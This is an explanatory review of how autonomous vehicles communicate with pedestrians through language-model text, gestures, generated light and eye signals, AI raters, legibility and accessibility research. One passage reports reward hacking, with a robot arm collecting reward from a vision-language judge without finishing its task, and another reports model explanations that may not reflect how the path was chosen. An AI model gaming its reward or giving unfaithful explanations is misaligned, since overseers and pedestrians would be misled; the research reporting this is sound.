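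Above all, a pedestrian needs the message to match what the car does. If the display shows "Stopping", the car needs to stop, whether or not the text influenced its path. But text that matches the path only because both follow familiar patterns may no longer match in an unusual scene, where a composed message would be most useful. In another test, Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object that a model had named as its reason. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always follow them.

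Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They compared Alpamayo with a version trained further to improve its driving, using 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also show that an explanation can be consistent with the scene and the path at every step and still be an after-the-fact account, because the model may have calculated the path in another way.

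Researchers are trying to link the text a car generates more closely to the path it drives. *Commit2Drive* (2026) treats the stated decision as a commitment that restricts the path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks during driving whether the path follows the stated reasoning. For messages to pedestrians, a more direct method is to take the status from the plan the car has committed to and let the language model add a reason only if the planner recorded one.

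### Asking a question and recognising the answer

A language-based interface can also ask people what they intend to do. Dong and colleagues' system, for example, asks "Do you intend to pass first?" The question helps only if the vehicle can recognise the answer in time. The vehicle must also make clear whom it is asking, because two people at the same kerb may give different answers.

Fang and colleagues tried such an exchange with real cars on a test site in Shanghai. In their example, a human driver reached an intersection before the autonomous car and at a higher speed, so the language model classified the driver as aggressive. The autonomous car displayed "I will be Slower" and slowed down. The driver stopped anyway and said aloud, "I will be slower." The system converted the speech to text and changed the display to "I will be Faster", and the autonomous car drove through first.

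The exchange resolved a deadlock that could have lasted much longer. But the car had to withdraw its first message, and a pedestrian who had acted on that message could already have been in front of the car. The test also avoided several difficulties of ordinary traffic, since the drivers were experienced and had been asked to speak, their cars sent their positions by radio, and the system assumed that the drivers would do what they said. In simulations, the rate of encounters that ended without a collision or deadlock fell by an average of 5% when the other drivers' spoken intentions were removed.

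Pedestrians usually have no radio link to the car. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset that provides one. It picks up the pedestrian's speech and hand movements, and displays the car's response in front of their eyes. The software recognises five requests: stop, go ahead, slow down, go around an obstacle and wait for more people. If its confidence is below 0.8, it sends nothing to the car. The car always decides whether a request is safe, and the headset shows whether the car has accepted it.

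The system took 366 milliseconds to recognise a request on a computer the pedestrian carried and 440 milliseconds with help from a nearby server. A car at 30 km/h covers three to four metres in that time. The system is fast partly because it chooses among only five known requests, just as selecting a template is faster than writing a sentence.

The carried computer got 7.0% of words wrong and the server 2.9%. Added traffic noise raised these rates to 8.0% and 3.4%. At the 7.0% rate, about one in five three-word commands would contain a wrong word if errors were independent, though a wrong word does not always change the meaning. The recordings were computer-generated speech, without the accents, hesitations or wind noise of a real street.

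Clérigo and colleagues also asked 124 people, mostly aged 20 to 24 and from Portuguese networks, which commands they would use. "Car, stop" was the first choice of 68%. They liked "Car, go around that" least, and some objected that it would make the pedestrian responsible for directing traffic. The team demonstrated the complete exchange outdoors with a small autonomous vehicle, but did not test whether it changed how people crossed. The exchange requires a headset, which few pedestrians are likely to wear, so cars will mostly depend on gestures for answers from people on the street.

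### How accurately software reads gestures

In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) trained a classifier to sort pedestrians' gestures into "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "no gesture". Software marks 17 points on the pedestrian's body in each video frame, and the classifier uses 76 measurements, such as the average height of a hand and how fast it moves. It was right 87% of the time overall but recognised only 71% of the "stop" gestures. A raised hand can mean "stop" or "hello", and some "stop" gestures include repeated movements similar to those for "go".

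The percentages probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers selected 180 clips with clear meanings, each showing one person from the front, and cut out the frames before and after the gesture. The results are also consistent with a test set of only 54 clips, 17 of them showing "stop", in which case a single clip would change the "stop" figure by about six percentage points.

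General vision-language models did much worse in Bossen (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, which tested them without special training. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of detected gestures that were correct with the share of actual gestures that were found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for a baseline that used experts' descriptions of the gestures. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

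The task is harder still because the meaning of a movement depends on context. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025), which examined GPT-4 Vision's mistakes on real traffic videos, notes that people also raise their hands for reasons unrelated to the car, such as adjusting their clothes. Mistaking these movements for gestures matters because real gestures are rare. Mahdi and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 2% of pedestrians gestured explicitly before crossing, which would be at most 20 in 1,000. If the software wrongly detected a gesture in 5% of the other 980, it would produce 49 false detections, more than twice the number of real gestures.

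People may gesture more once they know that cars respond. Mahdi and colleagues also cite a virtual-reality study in which pedestrians used gestures in 70% of their encounters with autonomous vehicles. More gesturing would reduce the share of false detections, but people would also depend more on cars recognizing their gestures correctly.

If the software mistakes a movement for "stop", the car loses a few seconds, but if it mistakes a raised palm for "go", the car may drive towards someone who has just asked it to wait. The car can therefore slow down or stay stopped in response to an uncertain gesture, but it needs other evidence, such as the pedestrian stepping back from the kerb, before it treats a wave as permission to go.

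## Language models that design lights, eyes and gestures

A language model can also compose signals without words. The vehicle's software gives the model a message, such as "I am about to start moving", and the model turns it into a sequence of lights, eye movements or gestures. These signals do not require a shared language. An arm or a pair of eyes can also point to the person or place concerned, which a uniformly pulsing light band cannot do.

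The idea comes from robotics. In *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models*, Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to control a mobile robot with a movable head, a light strip and a voice. When they asked for a silent greeting to a passer-by, GPT-4 first described what a person would do, such as make eye contact and nod. It then described how the robot could do something similar with its head and lights, and wrote the code. Users could correct the result in ordinary language. In online surveys, people rated the corrected behaviours well, in some cases better than those designed by a professional animator.

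### From a message to a sequence

Xia and colleagues used a similar method for vehicles and delivery robots. They gave the language model a message, a description of the scene, and instructions for controlling one of four devices:

- Eyes on the front of the vehicle. The model sets the direction of the pupils and their distance from the centre.
- An arm on the roof with five movable parts, which can point or wave.
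- A light bar with 15 lights in an arc, each either on or off.
- A screen that shows a series of emoji faces.

Four of the eight messages concerned the vehicle or robot itself, such as "I am stuck. Could you please help me out?" Two warned a pedestrian or a driver about someone hidden from view. The other two were for a group of people, such as a delivery robot's announcement that it was about to turn right. For the light bar, the model writes "on" or "off" for each light. Its output for that announcement might look like this, shortened here to 1 for "on" and 0 for "off":

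```
[
[111110000000000, medium],
[111111111100000, medium],
[111111111111111, medium]
]
```

Each line gives the state of the 15 lights, listed here from the robot's left to its right, and the speed of the change. The lit part grows towards the right in three steps. A "medium" change takes 0.167 seconds, so the sequence lasts half a second. Xia and colleagues found that the models handled timing better with words such as "medium" than with seconds, possibly because a model has no information about the device's size or where people are standing.

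Someone facing the robot sees the light move to their left, the direction the robot will go. If the model confused the robot's point of view with the person's, the light sequence would still be valid but would point the wrong way.

### As good as human designs, but rarely clear

For each of the 32 combinations of message and device, four language models each produced two designs and two human experts each produced one. Software turned the 320 designs into video clips. Forty people each watched 80 clips, so every clip received ten ratings. The participants knew each clip's intended message and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the clip expressed it consistently.

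| Designer | All devices | Eyes | Arm | Face | Light bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 2.77 | 2.54 | 3.11 | 2.64 | 2.79 |
| OpenAI o1 | 2.73 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.51 | 2.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.56 | 2.55 | 2.92 | 2.30 | 2.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.54 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.43 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o | 2.40 | 2.51 | 2.62 | 2.22 | 2.27 |

Overall, o1's scores did not differ significantly from the human experts' (*p* = 0.69), while the other three models scored significantly lower. But both o1 and the experts scored below 3, the middle of the scale, so even people who knew the message tended not to agree that the designs expressed it. Pedestrians would not know the message in advance, so they would probably understand even less.

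The arm did best, probably because most of the messages involved a direction or a place. Among the human experts' designs for the arm, face and light bar, the face did worst. It was also the worst of all four devices for every model. Faces show emotion most easily, but none of the eight messages expressed an emotion.

Some of the weakest designs tried to express too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added gestures of thanks to an arm sequence and an eye sequence, which scored 1.8 and 1.9. According to Xia and colleagues, people could mistake the arm movement for a refusal and the eye movement for a request for help. Unlike a written "thank you", which is harmless, a gesture of thanks gives people another movement to interpret. By contrast, a human expert's face sequence warning of a hidden bus left out the bus's direction and scored 4.2. Participants also generally preferred shorter clips.

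Newer models have since surpassed all four of these and may well produce better designs. But the human experts also scored low, which suggests that the devices are part of the problem. Even an expert could hardly use fifteen lights, with no control over their colour or brightness, to tell a pedestrian that a vehicle is approaching from a blind spot on the left.

### Training a designer on an AI rater's scores

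Collecting human ratings for every new design is slow and expensive, so Xia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model as the rater in *SEE2REFINE*. They trained smaller language models on its scores, with a separate model to design signals for each of the light bar, the eyes and the arm.

The researchers first combined six factors, including the type of road user, the type of message, and the direction and distance from which the person sees the vehicle, into 6,912 scene conditions. Three large language models each wrote a message for every condition, 20,736 in total, and the researchers kept the 70% that differed most from one another. The large models then wrote six sequences for each remaining scene and device.

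Software rendered the sequences as clips from the road user's viewpoint, with a plain background and four frames per second. The rater, GPT-5-mini, assessed each clip in two phases. It first guessed the message, stated how certain it was, and rated its trust in the vehicle and whether the message seemed to be for the viewer. The researchers then revealed the intended message, and the rater judged whether it would accept the signal in daily life and how consistently the movement expressed the message. They combined the results into one score:

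*K* = *κs* + *t* + *τ* + *u* + *c*

Here *κ* is the rater's certainty about its guess, and *s*, reported in the results on a scale from 0 to 1, is the similarity between the guess and the intended message. The other terms are targeting (*t*), trust (*τ*), acceptance (*u*) and consistency (*c*), each rated from 1 to 9.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to design the sequences. They first trained it on the highest-scoring sequences to teach it the required output format, then ran three rounds of preference training. In each round, they selected a fifth of the scenes, favouring those that still lacked a good design, and had the model write up to six new sequences for each. They discarded malformed sequences and rendered and scored the rest. They then paired sequences for the same scene whose scores differed by at least four points, and trained the model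 to make the higher-scoring one more likely and the other less likely.

The results for the light bar show what this training improved and what it did not:

| Stage | Overall score | Acceptance | Similarity of the guess | Malformed sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.4 | 4.85 | 0.377 | Under 0.01% |
| After round 1 | 27.4 | 5.67 | 0.352 | 6.06% |
| After round 2 | 28.1 | 5.92 | 0.359 | 10.06% |
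| After round 3 | 28.0 | 5.89 | 0.373 | 11.31% |

Training raised the rater's acceptance of the light signals by about a fifth when it was given their meaning, but did not make its guesses of that meaning more accurate. The guesses did improve slightly for the eyes and the arm. The scoring formula encouraged the result for the lights because the guess contributed only about 2.6 of the final 28.0 points, although pedestrians have to work out what a signal means without being told.

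By the third round, about one light-bar sequence in nine was malformed, compared with almost none for the other devices. Xia and colleagues suspect the format, which describes 16 lights with a string such as 0000000011111111, because language models handle long runs of digits poorly. The training procedure may also have contributed, because the researchers discarded malformed sequences before scoring. These sequences therefore never appeared as the worse option in a training pair, and training did not directly penalize them. A simple check can catch a string with 15 or 17 digits and switch to a fixed signal, but it cannot detect a correctly written sequence that lights the wrong side.

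### How people rated the trained designs

Eighteen people aged 21 to 30 then rated designs from five models. Nine people rated the eyes and the other nine rated the light bar. The eight messages came from the 2025 study. Participants rated each clip twice, first without knowing the message and then after being shown the message.

Preference training raised the small model's average ratings by 7.7% for the eyes and 7.9% for the light bar. Three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, still did better without that training. On the nine-point acceptance scale, the trained model averaged 4.4 for the eyes and 4.3 for the light bar, while the best commercial model for each device averaged 5.4 and 5.3, just above the midpoint of 5. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the ranking is a poor guide to how good the best generated designs would be now.

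The improvement is also less certain than the percentages suggest. The paper describes most of the gains as statistically significant, but the detailed tests it reports compare all five models at once, so the commercial models alone could have produced the differences. Agreement between participants was also low, with intraclass correlations of 0.13 for the eyes and 0.09 for the light bar, where 1 would mean full agreement. This does not rule out comparing the models, because each person rated every model's designs for one device, but another nine people could give quite different average scores.

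People's ratings also rose less than the AI rater's. For the light bar, preference training raised the AI rater's consistency score by at least 27% and the human participants' score by 3.5%. The two tests used different messages, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the improvement in the AI rater's scores did not carry over to people's ratings.

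Rendering and scoring happen only during training, so a vehicle could use the trained model without them. But the model took about seven seconds per scene on the researchers' hardware, which is too slow for a car approaching a crossing. A more practical use would be to generate many designs in advance, test the best ones on people and store the successful ones as fixed signals. Pedestrians could also learn these signals, which they could not do if the pattern changed with every scene.

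### Whether AI raters can stand in for pedestrians

How well an AI rater predicts people's opinions depends on the device. In their 2025 study, Xia and colleagues had a vision-language model, QVQ-Max, rate the same designs as the 40 participants. The table shows the correlation *r* between the two sets of ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in people's ratings that the AI ratings account for. The last column shows how often the AI rater put two designs in the same order as people did, counting only pairs it scored clearly differently. Guessing would match people's order about half the time.

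| Device | Correlation (*r*) | Variation accounted for (*r*²) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bar | 0.24 | 6% | 57% |
| Face | 0.37 | 14% | 63% |
| Eyes | 0.43 | 19% | 73% |
| Arm | 0.55 | 30% | 84% |

The AI rater was therefore moderately useful for the arm but nearly useless for the light bar. Of the four designs, the light bar is the most similar to the light bands that researchers test most often. The rater also gave higher scores than people did and did not favor short clips. Pedestrians have only a few seconds to read a signal, so a rater that ignores length will give high scores to signals that take too long.

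Trust was particularly hard for the rater in See2Refine to judge. Its average trust ratings for the light bar stayed between 6.7 and 6.9 out of 9 for every version of the designer, so they hardly helped to separate good designs from bad ones. Human participants gave the trained light-bar designs an average of 5.0, although for different messages. The researchers suggest that trust is a more complex judgement than acceptance and depends on surroundings that the clips left out. A single clip also cannot show how trust builds over repeated encounters, as people see whether a vehicle does what it signals.

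AI raters do much better with written messages. In *Cross or Nah?*, Alam and Bazilinskyy (2025) had 13 vision-language models act as pedestrians and rate their confidence about crossing, from 0 to 100, for 227 images of an automated vehicle with text on its display. They averaged 15 trials per model and compared the results with 1,438 people's ratings of the same images.

The best model, Gemma 3 27B, reached a correlation of 0.85, followed by GPT-4o at 0.84. MiniCPM-V, the weakest model the researchers single out, reached 0.42. When the models also received their previous answers, as a person in an experiment would remember earlier trials, GPT-4o fell only to 0.81 but MiniCPM-V fell to −0.01. One model then answered 75 for every image, another answered 0 every time, and a third gave no answer at all. Some models also occasionally read more into a display than was there and told the pedestrian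 to cross when the display did not, which is harder to notice than a repeated or missing answer.

A high correlation does not show that a model's ratings are as cautious as people's. If a model rated every image 20 points higher than people did, the correlation would still be 1, but its ratings would favor crossing far more often. The task also mainly tested reading, since "Walk" and "Stop" are easy to tell apart in a still image. The meaning of a light bar may depend on how it changes, which a still image cannot show.

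*Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* uses simulated pedestrians more cautiously, as a preview before a study with real people. The simulated pedestrians judge a car with a light strip, animated eyes or no display, both when it stops and when it drives on. If the car always stopped, a rater that approved every crossing would look accurate.

### When the rater misperceives the signal

The correlation for the light bar was low because QVQ-Max consistently treated the lights as always on, even when they switched off during the clip. Xia and colleagues found this error in the explanations that the model gave for its scores.

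The clips may have contributed to this. The AI rater's version had six frames per second, or one every 0.167 seconds. At the "fast" setting the bar changes every 0.083 seconds, so a flashing bar completes a full cycle in 0.167 seconds. Every frame would then show the bar at the same point in its cycle, and it could look constantly lit. The human participants watched 24 frames per second and could see the flashing.

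See2Refine used only four frames per second and limited how quickly the devices could change so that the frames would capture the movement. However, it also lists light-bar changes as short as 0.1 seconds, and some of these would fall between frames.

More frames might not be enough, because vision-language models have had trouble with information that exists only in movement. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 451 videos in which each frame looks like random noise and a word, object or scene becomes visible only when the video plays. People recognised about 98% of them, but the models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised none. A light bar is easier because each frame shows which lights are on, and newer models may do better on both tasks. But a rater that relies on individual frames can miss the difference between a flashing light and a steady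 one.

This matters more when the design model is trained on the rater's scores than when the rater only gives a final score. Suppose the model proposes two light-bar designs for "I am about to start moving", one that flashes quickly and one that stays lit. If the rater registers both as steady, it gives them about the same score, and training does not steer the model towards the flash, even if people would notice it sooner. If a third design forms a pattern that looks good in still frames, training will favour it. The next round then starts from a model that is already more likely to produce such patterns, so the error can grow.

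As a rough estimate, if AI and human ratings are linearly related, a light-bar design that the AI rater places two standard deviations above average should be only about 0.48 standard deviations above average for people (2 × the correlation of 0.24). For an arm design, the figure is 1.09. The real benefit after training may be smaller still, because training searches for designs with high scores, including some that the rater overrates.

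Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a simulated robot arm had to assemble a nut. A vision-language model judged whether the robot had succeeded, but it often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the part. During training, the robot collected more and more reward without ever completing the task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in models that answer questions about images. Their scores can rise while their reasoning about the images gets worse.

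In See2Refine, people's ratings rose along with the AI rater's, though by less, so it did not fail in this way. But the AI rater could still have rewarded some designs for the wrong reasons, and more rounds of training would give the designer more chances to exploit those errors.

Asking the rater a more detailed question helps only to some extent. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), software searched for images that a vision-language model would approve, such as a clock showing 4:45. Some images fooled the model, and others satisfied the literal question without showing what the researchers wanted. Adding explicit conditions to the question closed a few loopholes, but this method became unreliable with four or more conditions. Querying the model several times for each image worked better but took more computation. Repeated questions would not help the model judge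 a flashing light if the light is lit in every frame it sees.

Gumbsch and colleagues instead corrected the rater before training began. A person marked the moment of success in three to ten demonstrations of the task, and a second model used these to rewrite the rater's instructions until the rater made fewer false reports of success. The robot then learned considerably better. For vehicle signals, researchers could do the same with a small set of clips that people have rated, including pairs that differ only in whether the light flashes. If people score the two clips in a pair differently but the rater scores them the same, the rater is not ready to train a light-bar designer.

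## Making messages readable, audible and understood

A true and timely message still fails if a pedestrian can't read it, can't hear it or misunderstands it. Text is the most demanding form because a pedestrian must be close enough to make out the letters and still have time to read them before the car arrives.

### Letter height and reading time

Whether someone can read a letter depends mainly on the angle it covers in their view. For a letter of height *h* at distance *d*, covering an angle *θ*,

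*h* = 2*d* × tan(*θ*/2)

Designers usually give this angle in arcminutes, which are sixtieths of a degree. The car in the opening example starts to brake 30 metres from the pedestrian. For letters that cover 20 arcminutes at that distance,

*h* = 2 × 30 × tan(10′) ≈ 0.17 m

so they must be about 17 cm high.

Guidance on the angle varies. The *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023), which covers computer screens, sets a minimum letter height of 16 arcminutes, or 14 cm at 30 metres. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) cites research in which people read letters smaller than about 22 arcminutes (19 cm at 30 metres) faster and with fewer errors when each letter had a grid of 7 × 9 dots instead of 5 × 7. Twenty arcminutes is therefore a reasonable target, though a little small for a coarse display.

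Rules for fixed signs differ much more. The US sign manual, as quoted in Carmanah's *FHWA MUTCD Requirements and Guidelines* (2019), recommends one inch of letter height for every 30 feet, which is 8 cm at 30 metres. California's accessibility rules for low-resolution electronic signs, which Corada reproduces, work out at about 50 cm at that distance, and a word that size would not fit on most cars.

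The National Academies' guidelines allow drivers a reading time of one second for each word of four to eight letters, or two seconds for each unit of information, whichever is longer. A unit is one fact expressed in one to four words, such as "major accident". The table applies the 20-arcminute target to a car travelling at a steady 30 km/h, assuming that the pedestrian needs one second to notice the display. The third column uses the narrowest letters and gaps recommended for roadside signs in *Changeable Message Signs* (2026) by Caltrans, California's transport department.

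| Readable from | Letter height | Letters on a line 1.5 m wide | Time until the car arrives | Time left for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 7 cm | 22 | 1.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 20 m | 12 cm | 13 | 2.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 30 m | 17 cm | 9 | 3.6 s | 2.6 s |
| 50 m | 29 cm | 5 | 6.0 s | 5.0 s |

Larger letters give pedestrians more time to read a message, but fewer letters fit on the display. At 30 metres, pedestrians can read two words and one line holds nine letters, so "STOPPING" fits but "YOU CAN CROSS" needs a second line. The Tongji system's message, "I am slowing down; please go ahead", contains two units of information and would take at least four seconds to read. A braking car arrives later than the table assumes, but pedestrians need the message early, when a car stopping for them still moves just like one slowing to turn.

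Scrolling lets a short display show a longer sentence, but the reader has to wait for each word. Caltrans prohibits scrolling, flashing and animated text on roadside message signs.

Real displays can be even smaller. *EU-Project HEIDI* (Leute, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from a European research project with BMW and the lighting manufacturer Marelli. It has 24 × 16 lights spaced 10 mm apart. With its long side horizontal, it could show four letters of 5 × 7 lights, each 7 cm high and readable from about 12 metres. Simple patterns can be recognised from further away. In tests with 27 people and more than 1,050 encounters, pedestrians and stopping cars were 2.9 metres further apart with the display than without it.

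*How much space is required?*, an experiment with 30 people, found that text had to be larger than a symbol to be legible from the same distance. Participants in Schmidt-Wolf and Feil-Seifer's 2022 study, *Vehicle-To-Pedestrian Communication Feedback Module*, preferred symbols to text, lights and projections. However, people may not understand a symbol even when they can see it clearly.

### Sunlight and viewing angle

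Leute and colleagues recommend a display brightness of more than 9,000 candelas per square metre on a bright day and 700 to 1,500 at night. For highway signs, the National Academies' guidelines recommend 850 to 1,000 with the sun overhead and only 30 at night, when letters that are too bright blur into the background. The figures may not be directly comparable, but both sources recommend making a display many times brighter by day than by night.

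*Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) reports outdoor tests in which people could see the vehicle before they could see its signals, both in sunshine and under cloud. At night, they saw the signals first.

The viewing angle matters most at close range. The HEIDI display shines up to 40 degrees to one side. A pedestrian standing three metres to that side of the display's centre line is outside its range once the car is within about 3.6 metres, possibly just when she wants to check that the car is still waiting. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) proposes a readability score that covers distance, horizontal viewing angle and adjustment to the light.

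### Persuasive words and safe words

Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2022), in *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario*, compared 227 messages, 180 in English and 47 in Spanish. They recruited 1,438 people online and kept the answers of 908 from 54 countries, more than half of them from Venezuela. Each participant saw 80 of the messages, one at a time, on a display above the number plate of a photographed car, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show whether they would cross.

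The researchers measured how strongly each message pushed people towards either answer:

compellingness = 2 × |average willingness to cross − 50|

Averages of 80 and 20 both give a score of 60. Instructions such as "OK TO CROSS" and "DON'T PASS" scored higher than status messages such as "STOPPING", which left more people in doubt. Of the English messages, "CONTINUE PLEASE" encouraged crossing the most and "DO NOT WALK PLEASE" discouraged it the most.

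Instructions also produced faster answers. For the English messages, the researchers estimated the typical response time as

time in milliseconds = 3,911 + 59.3 × number of characters − 245 if the message is an instruction

Most of the 3.9 seconds probably comes from the task of looking at a photograph and moving a slider, so the formula is more useful for comparing messages than for predicting reading times. An extra eight-letter word adds about half a second, which is half of what the road guidelines allow. Those guidelines are for drivers, who have to steer as they read, while Bazilinskyy and colleagues' participants had nothing else to watch. A pedestrian checking several cars probably needs more time per word than the participants did, but less than a driver.

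Some messages left the average close to 50, but for different reasons:

| Message | Average willingness to cross | Standard deviation | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YIELDING | 46.4 | 21.5 | 4.9 s |
| I SEE YOU | 52.0 | 24.5 | 4.5 s |
| I'M SLOWING DOWN | 50.7 | 26.0 | 5.0 s |
| WAITING | 51.3 | 30.8 | 4.2 s |
| I DON'T POSE ANY DANGER | 53.2 | 31.3 | 5.4 s |
| WON'T GO | 48.2 | 33.0 | 5.2 s |

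The standard deviation measures how much people's answers varied. Many people were unsure whether to cross after "I SEE YOU", which is reasonable because a car may detect someone and still drive on. People disagreed more after "WON'T GO". Bazilinskyy and colleagues advise against such phrases because the wording is negative and it is unclear who won't go.

A persuasive message can be unsafe. The participants never had to cross a road, and the score does not depend on whether crossing would have been safe. Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that "CROSS PLEASE" could be dangerous if the pedestrian does not check the road. In Ye and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, "Walk" misled many people about the next lane. When a car has too little information about its surroundings, Bazilinskyy and colleagues recommend a message that people understand but that leaves the decision to them. By that standard,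 "I SEE YOU" is better than the more persuasive "CROSS PLEASE".

Status messages need careful wording. *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?* (2021), a separate study of 1,434 people, found that people tend to read a message as being about themselves. A car that displays "STOP" to announce its own stop may therefore seem to be giving an order. "STOPPING" is less likely to be misread this way. The study also found that the windshield is a poor place for a message.

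People may also value text that doesn't help them. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), 68% of participants rated text on the vehicle as important, but the text did not significantly change how quickly they decided to cross. The paper suggests that text that only identifies a vehicle as automated may make people less certain.

### Speech and sound in traffic

A spoken message has to be loud enough to hear over the traffic. In the open, sound from a small loudspeaker falls by about 20 decibels between one metre and ten metres, and by almost 30 decibels between one metre and 30 metres. If traffic noise at the kerb is 70 decibels and the message must arrive at least as loud, the loudspeaker must produce 90 decibels, measured at one metre, to reach a pedestrian ten metres away, and nearly 100 decibels to reach one 30 metres away. Everyone between the pedestrian and the car would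 hear the message louder than the pedestrian does.

These people may also think the message is meant for them, especially if it is "You can cross", because "you" fits anyone who hears it. "I'm stopping" is at least true no matter who hears it.

Tones are quicker than speech but less clear. Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, describe a video study in which many people heard a bell as calm and friendly, while others took it for an urgent warning. Some heard a low drone as a natural engine sound, and others found it unpleasant. In two other studies the paper cites, people preferred spoken messages to music.

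A spoken message also has a fixed length, and a listener cannot replay it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the car began to speak 1.5 seconds after it started to brake, and "I'm deaccelerating" lasted 1.3 seconds. If the car in the opening example did the same, it would be about 11 metres from the pedestrian when it finished speaking. The message played only once, so anyone who couldn't hear it over a passing lorry would have had to rely on what they could see.

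Talking cars become more of a nuisance as their number grows. Three of Xu and colleagues' 32 participants thought several talking cars would be annoying or overwhelming. People also stop paying attention to messages they hear or see too often. Caltrans warns that this happens with roadside signs and recommends using them sparingly. A car that speaks only when it yields to someone, and adjusts its volume to the traffic noise, would reduce these problems, but it could still speak dozens of times an hour at a busy crossing.

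### Deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

Xu and colleagues designed their study around people with hearing loss. They first held focus groups with six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists, who compared six visual designs. The groups ranked a light band best, followed closely by text and a symbol. Participants wanted the car to show clearly when it went from slowing down to standing still, and they wanted pedestrians to decide whether to cross.

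The researchers then tested these designs in virtual reality with 32 people. Sixteen had hearing loss, ranging from mild loss in one ear to profound loss in both, and most of them wore their usual hearing aids or implants. There were four displays, each tested with and without speech, and each participant crossed a street twice in each of these eight conditions. The light pulsed as the car slowed and stayed lit when it stopped. The text changed from "SLOWING" to "STOPPED", and the symbol changed from a standing figure to a walking one.

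| Display | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Time before stepping into the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 0.27 | 7.10 s |
| Light | 3.78 | 1.30 | 6.36 s |
| Light and text | 4.30 | 2.12 | 6.03 s |
| Light and symbol | 4.25 | 2.01 | 6.09 s |

Each display significantly shortened the wait compared with no display. Adding text or a symbol to the light raised people's ratings further, probably because many did not know what the light alone meant. Participants ranked the two combinations equally, but 14 of the 32 found the symbol unclear, especially the standing figure. Eight mentioned problems with the text, such as difficulty reading it from a distance.

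Speech raised trust from 3.74 to 4.08 and perceived safety from 1.17 to 1.68, but people did not step into the road any sooner or later. All 16 hearing participants could hear it, but only nine of the 16 with hearing loss could. None of the four who used British Sign Language understood the words in most conditions, and two heard nothing. One of those two heard the message when the researchers replayed it afterwards. Xu and colleagues suggest that this person missed it at first because they were concentrating on the crossing.

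Text cannot always fully replace speech. One participant pointed out that some people who sign prefer a language other than English. Several participants also disliked technical words such as "deaccelerating", and Xu and colleagues recommend "slow down" in both speech and text.

Participants with hearing loss looked at the car for 4.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.32 for the others. Xu and colleagues think the participants with hearing loss were being more cautious, but they were also older (45.6 years on average, against 25.6), so age could explain some or all of the difference. The automated car always stopped, so the experiment cannot show whether any group would notice a false signal.

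### Blind pedestrians, people with intellectual disabilities and children

Blind and partially sighted people may not be able to check a message against the car's movement. They tend to prefer speech to other sounds, and Xu and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study suggesting that more detailed spoken messages could reduce their mental effort. People reading a display, however, benefit from fewer words. A car could show "STOPPING" and say "I'm stopping at the crossing", provided both messages use the same verb and refer to the same manoeuvre.

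Sound alone doesn't suit everyone who has difficulty reading. An online video study by Haimerl and others, also summarised by Xu and colleagues, compared people with and without intellectual disabilities. Sound alone did worse than a visual signal or the two combined, and the combination had positive effects on quality and inclusion.

Combining signals can help people with different needs. Someone with dyslexia can use the light, and someone who is colour-blind can use the text or symbol. But combined signals can also overload people. One hard-of-hearing participant in Xu and colleagues' study called the speech a "hindrance rather than a help" because it interrupted his concentration. He caught only the word "stopped".

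The evidence on children is much weaker. Some of Xu and colleagues' adult participants thought that symbols or speech would help children, but this was only their opinion. Bazilinskyy and colleagues excluded everyone under 18. A young child may not be able to read "STOPPING", and one who has learned that a walking figure means "go" at traffic lights may treat the same figure on a car as permission to cross. A message for adults that leaves the decision to the pedestrian also relies on the pedestrian's ability to judge the rest of the traffic.

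### Language, politeness and culture

Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested 47 English messages and their Spanish translations. Participants whose web browsers were set to Spanish responded more strongly to the Spanish versions than to the English ones. On a short English test, these participants got an average of 2.86 of the five questions right, compared with 3.03 for people with English browsers, so many of them probably understood the English messages to some extent. English speakers seemed to have difficulty with the Spanish.

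Word-for-word translation can change a message. The study translated "GO" as "VAMOS", which usually means "let's go" and could suggest that the car is about to move. It translated "YIELDING" as "DEJANDOLE CRUZAR", or "letting you cross", which is clearer than the English. A language model could produce such translations in seconds, but speakers of the language would still have to test each one as a road message.

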